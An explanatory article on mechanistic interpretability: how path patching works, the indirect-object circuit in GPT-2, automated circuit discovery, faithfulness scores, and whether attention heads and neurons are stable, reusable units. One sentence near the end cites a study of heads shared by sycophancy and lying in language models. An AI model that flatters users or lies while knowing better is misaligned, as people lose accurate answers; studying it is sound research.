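# Why path patching results fail to transfer, and whether heads and neurons are stable units of computation

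## How path patching works and what it means for a result to transfer

Path patching is an experimental technique for tracing a neural network's behaviour to particular parts of the network and the connections between them. Researchers use it mostly on language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. The usual result is a circuit, a small set of parts and connections that supposedly produces the behaviour.

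A circuit found on one set of prompts often explains the model's behavior poorly on another set that most people would call the same task. Some researchers conclude that attention heads and neurons, which make up these circuits, are the wrong units for dividing a network. Others blame the datasets or the search for circuits. Who is right depends a good deal on what path patching measures and what someone means by saying that a circuit "transfers".

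### The transformer as a graph

Most circuit research concerns the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer keeps a vector for each token position, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. Each attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. A head moves information between positions. It compares a query vector at the current position with key vectors at that position and earlier ones, converts the matches into weights, and takes the weighted sum of the value vectors at those positions. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer processes each position separately, and its hidden units are called neurons. GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model from 2019 that most of these studies use, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

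Since every component only adds to the residual stream, each component's input is the sum of what all the earlier ones wrote. The network can therefore be treated as a computational graph whose nodes are the components (heads, MLP layers or neurons), with an edge from each component to every later one that reads its output. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small when the nodes are heads and MLP layers. Each edge is one term in a sum, so an experimenter can change what one component reads from another without directly changing any other component's input.

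The experimenter also picks the graph before any patching. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) lists the options for its nodes: whole heads; separate queries, keys and values; single neurons; or a node for each token position. Patching then finds important nodes among those in the graph.

### Patching a component, then patching an edge

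Activation patching needs two matched prompts. The clean prompt brings out the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt differs only in the information that matters. For subject–verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues pair "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are", with "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". The experiment takes three runs. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt and stores the activations, runs the clean prompt and records the output, then runs the clean prompt again with one component's activation overwritten by its corrupted value. Everything downstream recomputes. The output measure is usually the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one, and the change in it between the two clean runs is the component's effect. (This direction is noising. Denoising puts clean values into a corrupted run, and the two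 can disagree.)

Path patching is based on causal mediation analysis, which *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) applied to individual neurons and attention heads in a study of gender bias. A mediator is any variable through which the input affects the output. The total effect is the change in output when the whole input changes, so it doesn't identify which components are responsible. The indirect effect is the change in output when the input stays the same but the mediator takes the value it would have had under the other input. The direct effect is the part of the input's effect that reaches the output without passing through the mediator.

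A toy network illustrates the difference between patching a component and patching an edge. It has one input x, a component A that copies x, a component B that copies A, and an output equal to A + 3B. The clean input is x = 1, so A and B are both 1 and the output is 4. The corrupted input is x = 0, so A, B and the output are all 0.

- Patch A everywhere: B copies the 0 as well, and the output falls by 4.
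- Patch only the edge from A to B: B becomes 0, but the output still reads A = 1. The output is 1, a fall of 3.
- Patch only the edge from A to the output: B still reads A = 1, so the output is 0 + 3 = 3, a fall of 1.

Activation patching gives A a single score of 4, which is its total effect. Path patching splits that score by route into an indirect effect of 3, mediated by B, and a direct effect of 1. These add up to the total because the toy model is linear. Real transformers are nonlinear, so the effects of separate paths may not sum to the total effect.

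In a transformer the edge is harder to isolate, because a head's output reaches a later head by many routes. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to deal with this. The researcher names a sender (one head) and one or more receivers (say, the query input of a later head, or the final residual stream), and does four forward passes:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and store all activations.
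2. Run the clean prompt and store all activations.
3. Run the clean prompt with the sender set to its corrupted value and every other head frozen at its clean value. MLP layers and normalisation recompute. Save the value that each receiver would now take.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, overwriting only the receivers with those saved values, and let everything after them recompute.

The difference between the last pass's logit difference and the unpatched model's measures how much the sender affects the output through those receivers. Freezing the other heads in the third pass blocks every route through them. Routes through MLP layers stay open, so a "direct" path can still include MLP computation. Wang and colleagues average each measurement over more than 200 prompt pairs.

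*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. It rewrites the network so that each path has its own copy of the input. The toy example becomes x₀ + 3x₁, where x₀ feeds the short path and x₁ feeds the path through B. To test a hypothesis about which paths matter, the researcher feeds the clean input to those paths and the corrupted input to the rest. If the hypothesis is right, the output should hardly change. The average change, divided by the change when every path is corrupted, is the unexplained share. In the toy example, the hypothesis that only the path through B matters leaves 1 out of 4 unexplained, so it explains 75%.

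They tried this on induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. For example, if "Nathan" has already appeared, these heads help the model predict "athan" after a later "N". In a two-layer, attention-only transformer, the standard minimal account of how these heads work explained only 28.2% of their effect. Adding paths in three rounds raised this to 48.6%, 55.2% and then 73.5%. The last gain came from noticing that one of the two heads also made any token that had appeared earlier more likely, whether or not it continued a pattern, which they call parroting. How much of each behavior an experiment picks up from that head therefore depends on the text.

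Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also state that path patching supports no claims outside the tested distribution. A path can look unimportant because its contributions happen to be near zero on the tested prompts, or because several contributions cancel. On this view, a circuit's failure on new prompts does not contradict the original result.

### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known circuit found with path patching is Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), which became the test case for much later work. GPT-2 small has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. To make the corrupted prompts, Wang and colleagues kept the template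 and used three unrelated names.

They worked backwards from the output. They first path patched from every head to the logits and found a few helpful late heads, whose corruption lowered the logit difference, and two whose corruption raised it. They then looked for the heads that write into the queries of the helpful heads, then for the heads that write into the values of those, and so on through earlier layers. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. The table writes heads as layer.head and uses the names from the example sentence.

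| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | At the token after the first "John", record which token came just before |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal by another route, using the Previous Token heads' record |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last position, pick up the signal and turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
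| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend in the same way, but lower the score of the name |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying when the regular Name Movers are knocked out |

The S-Inhibition heads pass on mostly information about where the repeated name stood, and less about which name it was. When Wang and colleagues inverted or scrambled the two signals separately, the logit difference was about 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the name signal. The position seems to be relative, because lengthening the start of the sentence without changing the distance between the two "Johns" had no effect.

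The circuit's 26 heads kept 87% of the model's logit difference when everything outside the circuit was replaced by average activations. Wang and colleagues also report weaknesses in this account. They searched greedily for sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the full model behave differently, and found sets that produced a difference of 3.09, almost as large as the model's original logit difference. They barely studied the MLP layers, and knocking out all of those after the first made the model fail the task.

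Wang and colleagues also built adversarial prompts. Since the circuit works by detecting the repeated name, they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names repeated. The model's error rate rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. This supports the circuit account, which predicts this kind of error. But the S-Inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", a pattern absent from the prompts used to find the circuit, and they say they do not fully understand this behavior.

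### Scoring a circuit

Figures like 87% are measures of faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that survives when only the circuit is left working. A common formula is

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where m is the output measure, C the circuit, G the whole model and ∅ the empty circuit, with every component patched or ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the model, and 0 means that it does no better than nothing. In the toy network the path through B alone scores (3 − 0)/(4 − 0) = 0.75.

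Scores from different papers are often not comparable. Wang and colleagues' 87% is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, with no floor subtracted. They also replace ablated activations with averages, while others use activations from a corrupted prompt. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, adds that researchers use "faithfulness" for two goals. One is to find the components that help the model perform. The other is to find everything that affects the behaviour, including components that hurt performance.

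A circuit can perform a task well without matching the model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a competition built on the benchmark, lists IOI circuits in the model Gemma-2 with an integrated performance score of 3.20. A circuit that matched the model at every size would score about 1. The listed circuits outperform the model they are meant to explain, presumably by leaving out components like the Negative Name Movers, so the high score is a bad result for anyone who wants to know how the model works.

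The result also depends on the corrupted prompt. If it replaces one of the names with a random name, the circuit is for choosing the indirect object over a random name, which is a narrower task than producing the indirect object. Two teams that use different corrupted prompts can therefore both report "the IOI circuit" when they have measured different behaviours.

### Automating the search

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit by hand, one set of receivers at a time. Conmy and colleagues automated this tracing with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). ACDC works backwards through the graph from the output. At each edge, it substitutes the corrupted activation and measures how much further the predictions move from the full model's, using KL divergence (a distance between probability distributions) averaged over the dataset. If the increase is below a chosen threshold,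 ACDC permanently removes the edge. On the Greater-Than task, where the model must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. It was less dependable elsewhere, and its results varied with the corrupted data, the metric, and in one case the order in which it visited the edges.

ACDC needs a forward pass for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced those passes with a gradient. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), scores an edge from u to v as

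$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$$

that is, the change in the sender's activation between the two prompts times the sensitivity of the loss to the receiver's input. Two forward passes and one backward pass score every edge at once. The researcher averages the scores over many prompt pairs and keeps the top k edges. It recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC overall, which is odd, because its scores track real patching effects poorly: on a small model that completes Python docstrings, the two had an R² of only 0.27.

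The gradient can be near zero at the clean activation even when moving all the way to the corrupted one would change the output a lot. Hanna and colleagues' EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients) addresses this by averaging the gradient over several blends of the clean and corrupted inputs, five in their experiments. Across six tasks in GPT-2 small, its circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, and on subject–verb agreement EAP's circuits were not faithful until they had 1,000 edges. On IOI, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from real patching scores quickly passed 0.8.

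*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows that most of this error comes from non-linearity in the network downstream of the patched component. Earlier fixes addressed curvature in the component itself, which was 2 to 66 times smaller than the downstream curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. The paper's second-order correction needs one extra backward pass, and a five-step version cut the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. More compute can therefore remove some of the noise in automated circuits. However, the correction works on one component at a time and omits the cross terms that appear when several change together.

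ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG all average over a dataset, so even if the estimate for each prompt is accurate, the average can reflect something that happens on only a few prompts. Arad and colleagues describe a competition team that noticed some edges help on some prompts of a task and hurt on others. The team resampled the training prompts and dropped the edges whose effect kept changing sign, and its circuits were among the closest matches to the full model.

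*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares two circuits for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, each found on a single prompt. One prompt was about senators watching television and the other began "The teachers the parent". The circuits shared about 13% of their edges. On one of the prompts, the full model favoured the right verb form by 0.12 in probability, while the other prompt's circuit favoured the wrong form by 0.22. Because the pair was hand-picked, we can't tell from it how common such failures are. But both prompts come from a single standard dataset, and a circuit averaged over that dataset would hide the difference between them.

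### Three claims behind "the circuit transfers"

In the simplest sense, a result transfers if the circuit stays faithful on new prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests this by taking the circuit found on one variant of a task, running it on the prompts of a second variant, and comparing its faithfulness with that of the circuit found on the second variant. A shortfall counts as a failure only if it exceeds the variation from resampling the prompts.

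Transfer between two tasks can work better in one direction than the other. Hanna and colleagues found that their circuit for hypernyms ("diamonds, and other" → "gems") scored 0.61 when run on naming the country of a capital city, while the capital–country circuit scored only 0.2 on hypernyms. This is probably because the hypernym circuit was much larger. A larger circuit contains more of the model, and the whole model, treated as a circuit, transfers perfectly to every task. A transfer score therefore means little unless the circuit's size is reported with it.

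A different claim is that the same components appear again. The usual measure is edge overlap, the Jaccard index of two circuits, which is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Overlap has to be judged against what the same task and chance would produce. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery*, circuits from two halves of the same set of prompts overlapped by only 0.58, and random sets of the same size by 0.026. Seven pairs of task variants failed to transfer in both directions, yet their circuits overlapped by 0.30 to 0.48, which is far above chance and not so far below the 0.58 for a single set of prompts.

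Hanna and colleagues found a strong correlation between overlap and faithfulness across tasks (0.83 for edges, 0.86 for nodes), but much of it comes from the extremes, such as circuits that share nothing and, as expected, do not transfer. In the middle range, overlap is of very little use for predicting transfer. The hypernym and capital–country circuits had a node overlap of 0.58 and transferred in only one direction, while two Greater-Than variants with an overlap of 0.64 transferred well in both.

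The most demanding claim is that each component keeps its role. This must hold for a head to count as a unit of computation, meaning a part whose job a researcher can state once and rely on across the inputs of interest. Wang and colleagues began to test this by running GPT-2 small on repeated sequences of random tokens. The two Previous Token heads scored highest of all heads for attending to the previous token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for induction, and heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to duplicates. Head 0.10 did not show its supposed behaviour.

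Even when a result transfers, the word "role" is ambiguous. Induction heads are named for predicting the next token of a repeated pattern. In the IOI circuit they attend in the same way, but the S-Inhibition heads use their output as a pointer to a position. Whether the induction heads have kept their role depends on whether "role" means what a head computes or how the rest of the network uses its output.

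*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) runs a sharper test of transfer. It patches the activations of a subject–verb agreement circuit from one sentence template into another and checks whether they control the verb's number. If they do, the components carry the information in the same form in both templates, which neither faithfulness nor overlap can establish. Patching across templates worked about as well as patching within one, except that patching from the simplest template into the others failed, although patching in the opposite direction worked. The circuit also worked on 36 pairs of new verbs and under most changes of wording, but not when an adverb came just before the verb. So circuits can transfer in this strong sense, at least for a regular piece of grammar.

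### What else could be the unit

If heads and neurons do not keep their roles, other kinds of units might. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the candidates and what it takes to search each kind. Testing N candidates one at a time takes on the order of N forward passes, so coarse units take less compute to search because there are fewer of them.

Whole layers are few and useful for finding roughly where something happens, but each carries so much information that finding the right layer explains little. Heads are still few enough to go through (144 in GPT-2 small), and they combine information across tokens. But each head outputs a whole vector, and the survey describes heads as "almost always polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Neurons are far more numerous. Each gives a single number, which is easy to read,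 but neurons are often polysemantic too. (The survey uses "neuron" for any single coordinate of an activation vector, not just a hidden unit of an MLP layer.) Sets of neurons might work better, but n neurons have 2ⁿ subsets, which is too many to test them all.

A concept may also lie outside the network's own coordinates, along a direction that mixes many neurons or in a subspace of several such directions. There are infinitely many of these directions and subspaces, so researchers have to learn them by optimisation. Supervised methods such as distributed alignment search use labelled data to find the subspace that carries a variable the researcher has already proposed. Sparse autoencoders need neither labels nor a proposed variable. They are auxiliary networks trained to reconstruct each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. However, they add parameters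 that were never part of the model, and their training can introduce artefacts. Some concepts may not fit a single direction. For example, researchers have found days of the week and months of the year laid out in circles.

Heads and neurons became the default units largely because a transformer has a finite list of them, which made them practical to patch. This isn't evidence that the model computes in those units. Path patching doesn't depend on them either. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues allow a node to be any function in a rewritten graph, including a projection onto a subspace, so if heads turned out to be poor units, the method could still be used with different nodes.

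## The case that attention heads are reusable parts

If heads are real parts of a model, a head that does a job in one task should do the same job in others. Otherwise every task would have its own circuit, and the full set of circuits would be about as hard to understand as the model. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) tested this by path patching two tasks with almost no wording in common, IOI and Colored Objects. It used GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, because GPT-2 small does badly on Colored Objects.

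### Two tasks, mostly the same heads

A Colored Objects prompt describes three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ends with a question about the colour of one of them. A solved example comes first to show that the answer should be a colour. GPT-2 medium always picks one of the three colours, but picks the right one only 49.6% of the time. On IOI, it gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every prompt.

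For IOI, Merullo and colleagues found the same groups of heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, with one change. The negative mover in the larger model, head 19.1, attends to the repeated name and lowers its score, which helps the model choose the correct name. This head also has the largest patching effect of any head.

The Colored Objects circuit works in three steps:

1. Duplicate token and induction heads detect that the object in the question ("pencil") appeared earlier.
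2. Content gatherer heads, mainly 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15, bring information about that object to the last position.
3. Mover heads attend from the last position to the colours and copy the one they attend to most.

The main difference from IOI is in the second step, where the content gatherers steer the movers towards the right answer, rather than away from a wrong one as IOI's inhibition heads do. When the researchers blocked the content gatherers' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about chance. Doing the same to random heads in those layers left it at 49.9%.

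To count the overlap, Merullo and colleagues ranked the heads at each stage of patching and kept the top 2%, the smallest share that included every head they had identified for both tasks. Together the two circuits contained 32 heads, and they shared 25 of them, or 78%. Only IOI used the three inhibition heads and the negative mover, and only Colored Objects used three content gatherers. The 78% is therefore a Jaccard index for heads, which leaves out edges and MLP layers and ignores how much each head matters. For example, head 15.14 is the most important mover for Colored Objects, while 18.5 matters much more for IOI. They say they have no exact way to quantify overlap, partly because there is no settled rule for when a head belongs to a circuit.

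Two other tasks give some idea of how much overlap to expect between unrelated circuits. Of the 18 components in the model's Greater-Than circuit, three also appear in the IOI circuit and four in the Colored Objects circuit. A circuit for naming capital cities has four of its 16 components in common with both, all of them movers. These overlaps of 17% to 25% are measured against the size of one circuit, which gives a higher figure than a Jaccard index would, so the real contrast with the 78% overlap between IOI and Colored Objects is even larger. But the researchers picked Colored Objects partly because it seemed to need the same strategy as IOI. The result shows that two different-looking tasks can use the same heads, but it is weak evidence of how often they do.

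### Repairing one circuit with the other

An intervention gives better evidence. In Colored Objects, the three inhibition heads (12.3, 13.4 and 13.13) are active, but they spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the solved example, which doesn't help the model choose between the colours. Head 19.1 attends mostly to the first token of the prompt. Merullo and colleagues forced all four heads to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours. If the heads keep their IOI roles, the inhibition heads should turn the mover heads' attention away from the wrong colours, and 19.1 should lower those colours' scores directly.

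| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention introduced no new errors, but the accuracy figures are less impressive than they look because the experimenters had to know which colours were wrong. The negative mover head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so making it attend to the wrong answers is almost certain to improve accuracy.

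The inhibition heads are more informative because they worked through the movers here, as they do in IOI. On prompts the model already got right, the movers' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. So the connection Wang and colleagues found between two groups of heads in one task also works in another when it gets the right input. That is much closer to what people mean by a "part" than a high overlap score is. Still, the unmodified model doesn't use the connection properly in Colored Objects. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the information about which object the question concerns arrives too late for the inhibition heads to use it.

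The overlap also shrinks in larger models. Of the ten most important heads for each task, the two tasks share five in GPT-2 large and none in GPT-2 XL. The same roles still appear on both tasks in GPT-2 XL, though different heads matter most. Four of its top IOI heads act as movers on both tasks, and a fifth acts as a negative mover on both.

### The same roles, filled by different heads

Something similar happens during training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked four simple tasks over 300 billion tokens of training in the Pythia models, which have 154 saved checkpoints for each size. The paper used EAP-IG to extract circuits from models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

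The roles of individual heads were unstable during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, 5.9, which promotes the next item in a sequence ("Monday" to "Tuesday"), weakened late in training just as head 11.0 took over. Performance on the tasks stayed steady through these changes.

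Tigges and colleagues then checked whether the IOI algorithm had changed along with the heads. They used path patching to measure how much of the output depends on the name movers and copy suppression heads (described below), how much of the upstream influence on those heads comes from the S-Inhibition heads, and how much of the influence on the S-Inhibition heads comes from induction and duplicate token heads. Each score is the effect of ablating the named group divided by the effect of ablating everything that could influence the same receiver. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. They did not shift dramatically when heads swapped roles, and they were similar in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

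This supports the claim that roles are stable, but not that particular heads keep them. "Head 4.6 copies names" is false for most of the training run, whereas "some heads copy the remaining name, and S-Inhibition heads steer them" is true from the time the circuit forms. Tigges and colleagues selected the heads afresh at each checkpoint, by how they behaved and whether ablating them hurt performance, so their method could only support claims about roles. It might also miss small changes in a role, because a head needed to score only 10% on a test of the relevant behaviour. Since training changes the weights, a swap between checkpoints doesn't show that heads also swap roles between two prompts in a finished model.

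Roles do not always recur across model families either. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) studied six models that each answered at least 98% of questions like "Is 1923 > 1987?" correctly. In the four Qwen models, one or two heads in a middle-to-late layer write the signal that decides the answer. In Llama and Gemma, the information appears earlier and is spread over more components.

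### One head across ordinary text

If a head plays the same role in different tasks, it should be possible to describe that role without mentioning any particular task. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives such a description for head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two Negative Name Movers in the IOI circuit. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends back to that token and lowers its score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love", and suppressing it makes "war" more likely.

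McDougall and colleagues tested this on OpenWebText, an open replication of the web text used to train GPT-2. They sampled from the 5% of completions where the head had the largest effect, and 80% of the sample fitted the description. They then removed everything from the head's direct effect on the output except copy suppression. The reduced head could respond only to the earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and could only lower those tokens' scores. The share of the effect that survived was

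$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{reduced}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{removed}}} = 76.9\%$$

where each D is the average KL divergence from the full model's predictions, first with the reduced head and then with the head's direct effect replaced by its average. This is a very good result for one sentence of description tested on general web text. It leaves about 23% unexplained, however, and the description does not specify when the head will act or how strongly.

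The general description also explains results that looked specific to one task, such as why the same computation has opposite effects on IOI in two models. In GPT-2 small, head 10.7 hurts IOI performance because it suppresses the name that the Name Movers have already predicted, which is the right one. Tigges and colleagues found that copy suppression heads help in Pythia's IOI circuit, because both names are already likely and the heads suppress the more repeated one.

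### Heads that change only the top answer

All these results depend on how researchers decide that a head matters. *Ghost Heads Across Training* (2026) compares two ways of scoring activation patching in OLMo-3-7B through pretraining, mid-training and a final stage of reinforcement learning. Greedy scoring uses only the model's top answer, while distributional scoring uses the probabilities of all possible outputs. The two methods agree on most components, but some attention heads, which the paper calls ghost heads, score high under greedy scoring and have almost no effect on the output probabilities. This could happen when two answers are nearly tied, since moving one from 49% to 51% changes the top answer but barely changes the probabilities.

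Ghost heads are most common when the training objective changes, and they become rarer within each phase. During mid-training, patching effects concentrate on a few heads where both scores agree, and reinforcement learning does not bring the ghost heads back. The pattern also appears in three model families. Someone who relied on greedy scores at the wrong checkpoint could therefore assign an important role to a head that hardly influences the model.

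This doesn't undermine Merullo and colleagues' list of heads, because they chose the heads by logit difference. But their accuracy figures are greedy scores, so the changes in the movers' attention and output are better evidence of reuse than the rise in accuracy to 93.7%.

### Reuse in larger models

The strongest recent evidence for reuse comes from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked the model to find a certain kind of item in a list, such as a fruit. They identified a set of heads, mostly in the middle layers, that attend to the items fitting the request. They then copied these heads' query vectors from a prompt asking for a fruit into a prompt that had a different list and asked for a vehicle. The model usually picked the fruit from the new list.

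Sen Sharma and colleagues found the heads using object categories and then tried the same heads on other kinds of request:

| Request | How often the intended item became the top choice | Rise in its logit |
|---|---|---|
| Object category | 86.3% | 9.03 |
| Person's profession | 83.6% | 7.33 |
| Landmark's country | 57.6% | 7.02 |
| Person's nationality | 50.4% | 5.04 |
| Rhyming word | 4.1% | 0.65 |

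So the heads select by meaning and are nearly useless for selecting by sound. The two measures also differ on landmarks, where the heads do much worse than on professions by the greedy measure (top choice) but about the same by logit. The greedy measure alone would make the heads seem more specialised than they are.

The same heads worked across languages and list formats, and heads found on any one of four selection tasks worked at least 70% of the time on the others. The heads failed when the question came before the list. The model can then mark each matching item as it reads the list, so it depends less on the filter heads at the end.

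Other work suggests that circuits that look different can share a core set of heads. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, studied how irrelevant facts pull a model towards the wrong answer, as when "The capital of Japan is Tokyo" makes "Tokyo" more likely as the capital of China. Earlier research had found largely different heads for different relations. Zheng and Shi searched Llama-3.1-8B separately for each of 19 relations, and once for all of them together, each time keeping the 80 heads whose removal best reduced this effect. The single-relation sets shared an average of about 33 heads with the combined set, compared with about six expected by chance. Removing the 80 heads that recurred most often across the separate searches worked nearly as well as removing the combined set, while removing heads that rarely recurred did almost nothing.

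Zheng and Shi also stress that 75 of the 80 heads in the combined set appear in at least one single-relation set. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 19 random sets of 80 heads, drawn from the model's 1,024, would together include about 63 of them. The core also doesn't fully explain the results, since each set still worked best on its own relation, and better on related relations than on unrelated ones.

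Sharing may be less common among the most important heads. In Gemma-9B, *K-MSHC* (2025) found very little overlap between the strongest heads for grammar and arithmetic tasks, but more among weaker heads. But IOI and Colored Objects share their strongest mover heads, perhaps because the last step in both tasks is copying a word from the prompt.

### What a shared head might be doing

Circuits can overlap heavily even when their tasks share no obvious algorithm. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits of heads and MLP layers for six tasks, including addition, IOI and school science questions, in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. With EAP-IG, circuits for different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did.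 Overlap depended even more on the search method than on the task, since circuits found for the same task by EAP-IG and by a second method overlapped by only 0.23.

Li and Subramani argue that comparisons like Merullo and colleagues' cannot distinguish a shared algorithm from parts that every task needs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits. Fourteen were MLP layers, which Merullo and colleagues did not count. The other three were heads, one of which attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text. The low overlap with the Greater-Than and capital-cities tasks suggests that the 25 heads in GPT-2 medium are not just parts that every task needs, but this evidence comes from only two comparison tasks.

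A stricter count does not fully solve the problem. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) looks for heads common to sycophancy and lying. It requires a head to rank near the top on both tasks, which use different content, compares the overlap with chance, and adds patching checks in models up to 70 billion parameters. But it ranks heads by how much their output changes, and a head can write equally large vectors in different directions on the two tasks.

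One of the best-understood heads has more than one job. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) examined head 12.0 of Pythia-1.4B on 128 random passages from The Pile, a large collection of training text. Its most common job was to promote the next item in a sequence, but it also helped complete acronyms, for example by attending to "Defense" when the next token was "OSD". Circuits for numbered lists and for acronyms could both include this head, and an overlap score would count it as shared even if it did a different job in each.

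## Neurons or learned features as the units inside MLP layers

Many circuits, including the one for IOI, depend on MLP layers as well as attention heads. Following a computation through an MLP layer with path patching requires nodes smaller than the layer itself. These can be either the layer's own neurons or features that a second network learns from the layer's activations.

A neuron reads the residual stream, turns what it reads into one number (its activation), and adds that number times a fixed vector to the residual stream. Leaving out a constant, the layer's output is the sum over its neurons:

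$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, w_i$$

The activations aᵢ depend on the prompt, but the output vectors wᵢ are weights and stay fixed. In models such as Llama and Qwen, an activation can be strongly negative, and the neuron then adds a vector in the direction of −wᵢ instead of wᵢ. Some researchers therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign, and call them its poles.

### Why many researchers gave up on neurons

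The most famous polysemantic neuron, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Language models seemed to be full of such neurons. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's October 2026 essay arguing for a return to neurons, cites two results from 2023. In a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on Anthropic's rubric, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

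The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in small networks that compressed five features into two dimensions and then recovered them through a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

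The pentagon arrangement is worthwhile only if features are sparse, because features that are on together can produce false readings. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so their overlap is cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and directions two steps apart overlap by cos 144° ≈ −0.81. If one feature is on, the readings are 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each neighbour and −0.81 for the other two. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small threshold can remove the 0.31s. But if two features on either side of a third are on together, the readings are only 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for the feature between them, which is absent.

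Packing works much better in high-dimensional spaces, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. If an MLP layer packs many more features than it has neurons in this way, its neurons must be polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how much of the toy result generalises to real networks.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out. Suppose there are two neurons and two features. One feature raises both neurons, and the other raises the first and lowers the second. Each neuron then responds to both features, because the features don't line up with individual neurons. But there are only as many features as neurons, and the features' directions don't interfere with each other.

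Whether features should line up with neurons depends on the architecture. The residual stream has no preferred axes, because one could rotate it, adjust the weights to match and get a model that behaves identically. Inside an MLP layer, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to align features with neurons. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis and usually use the word "neuron" only for the basis directions of such a basis.

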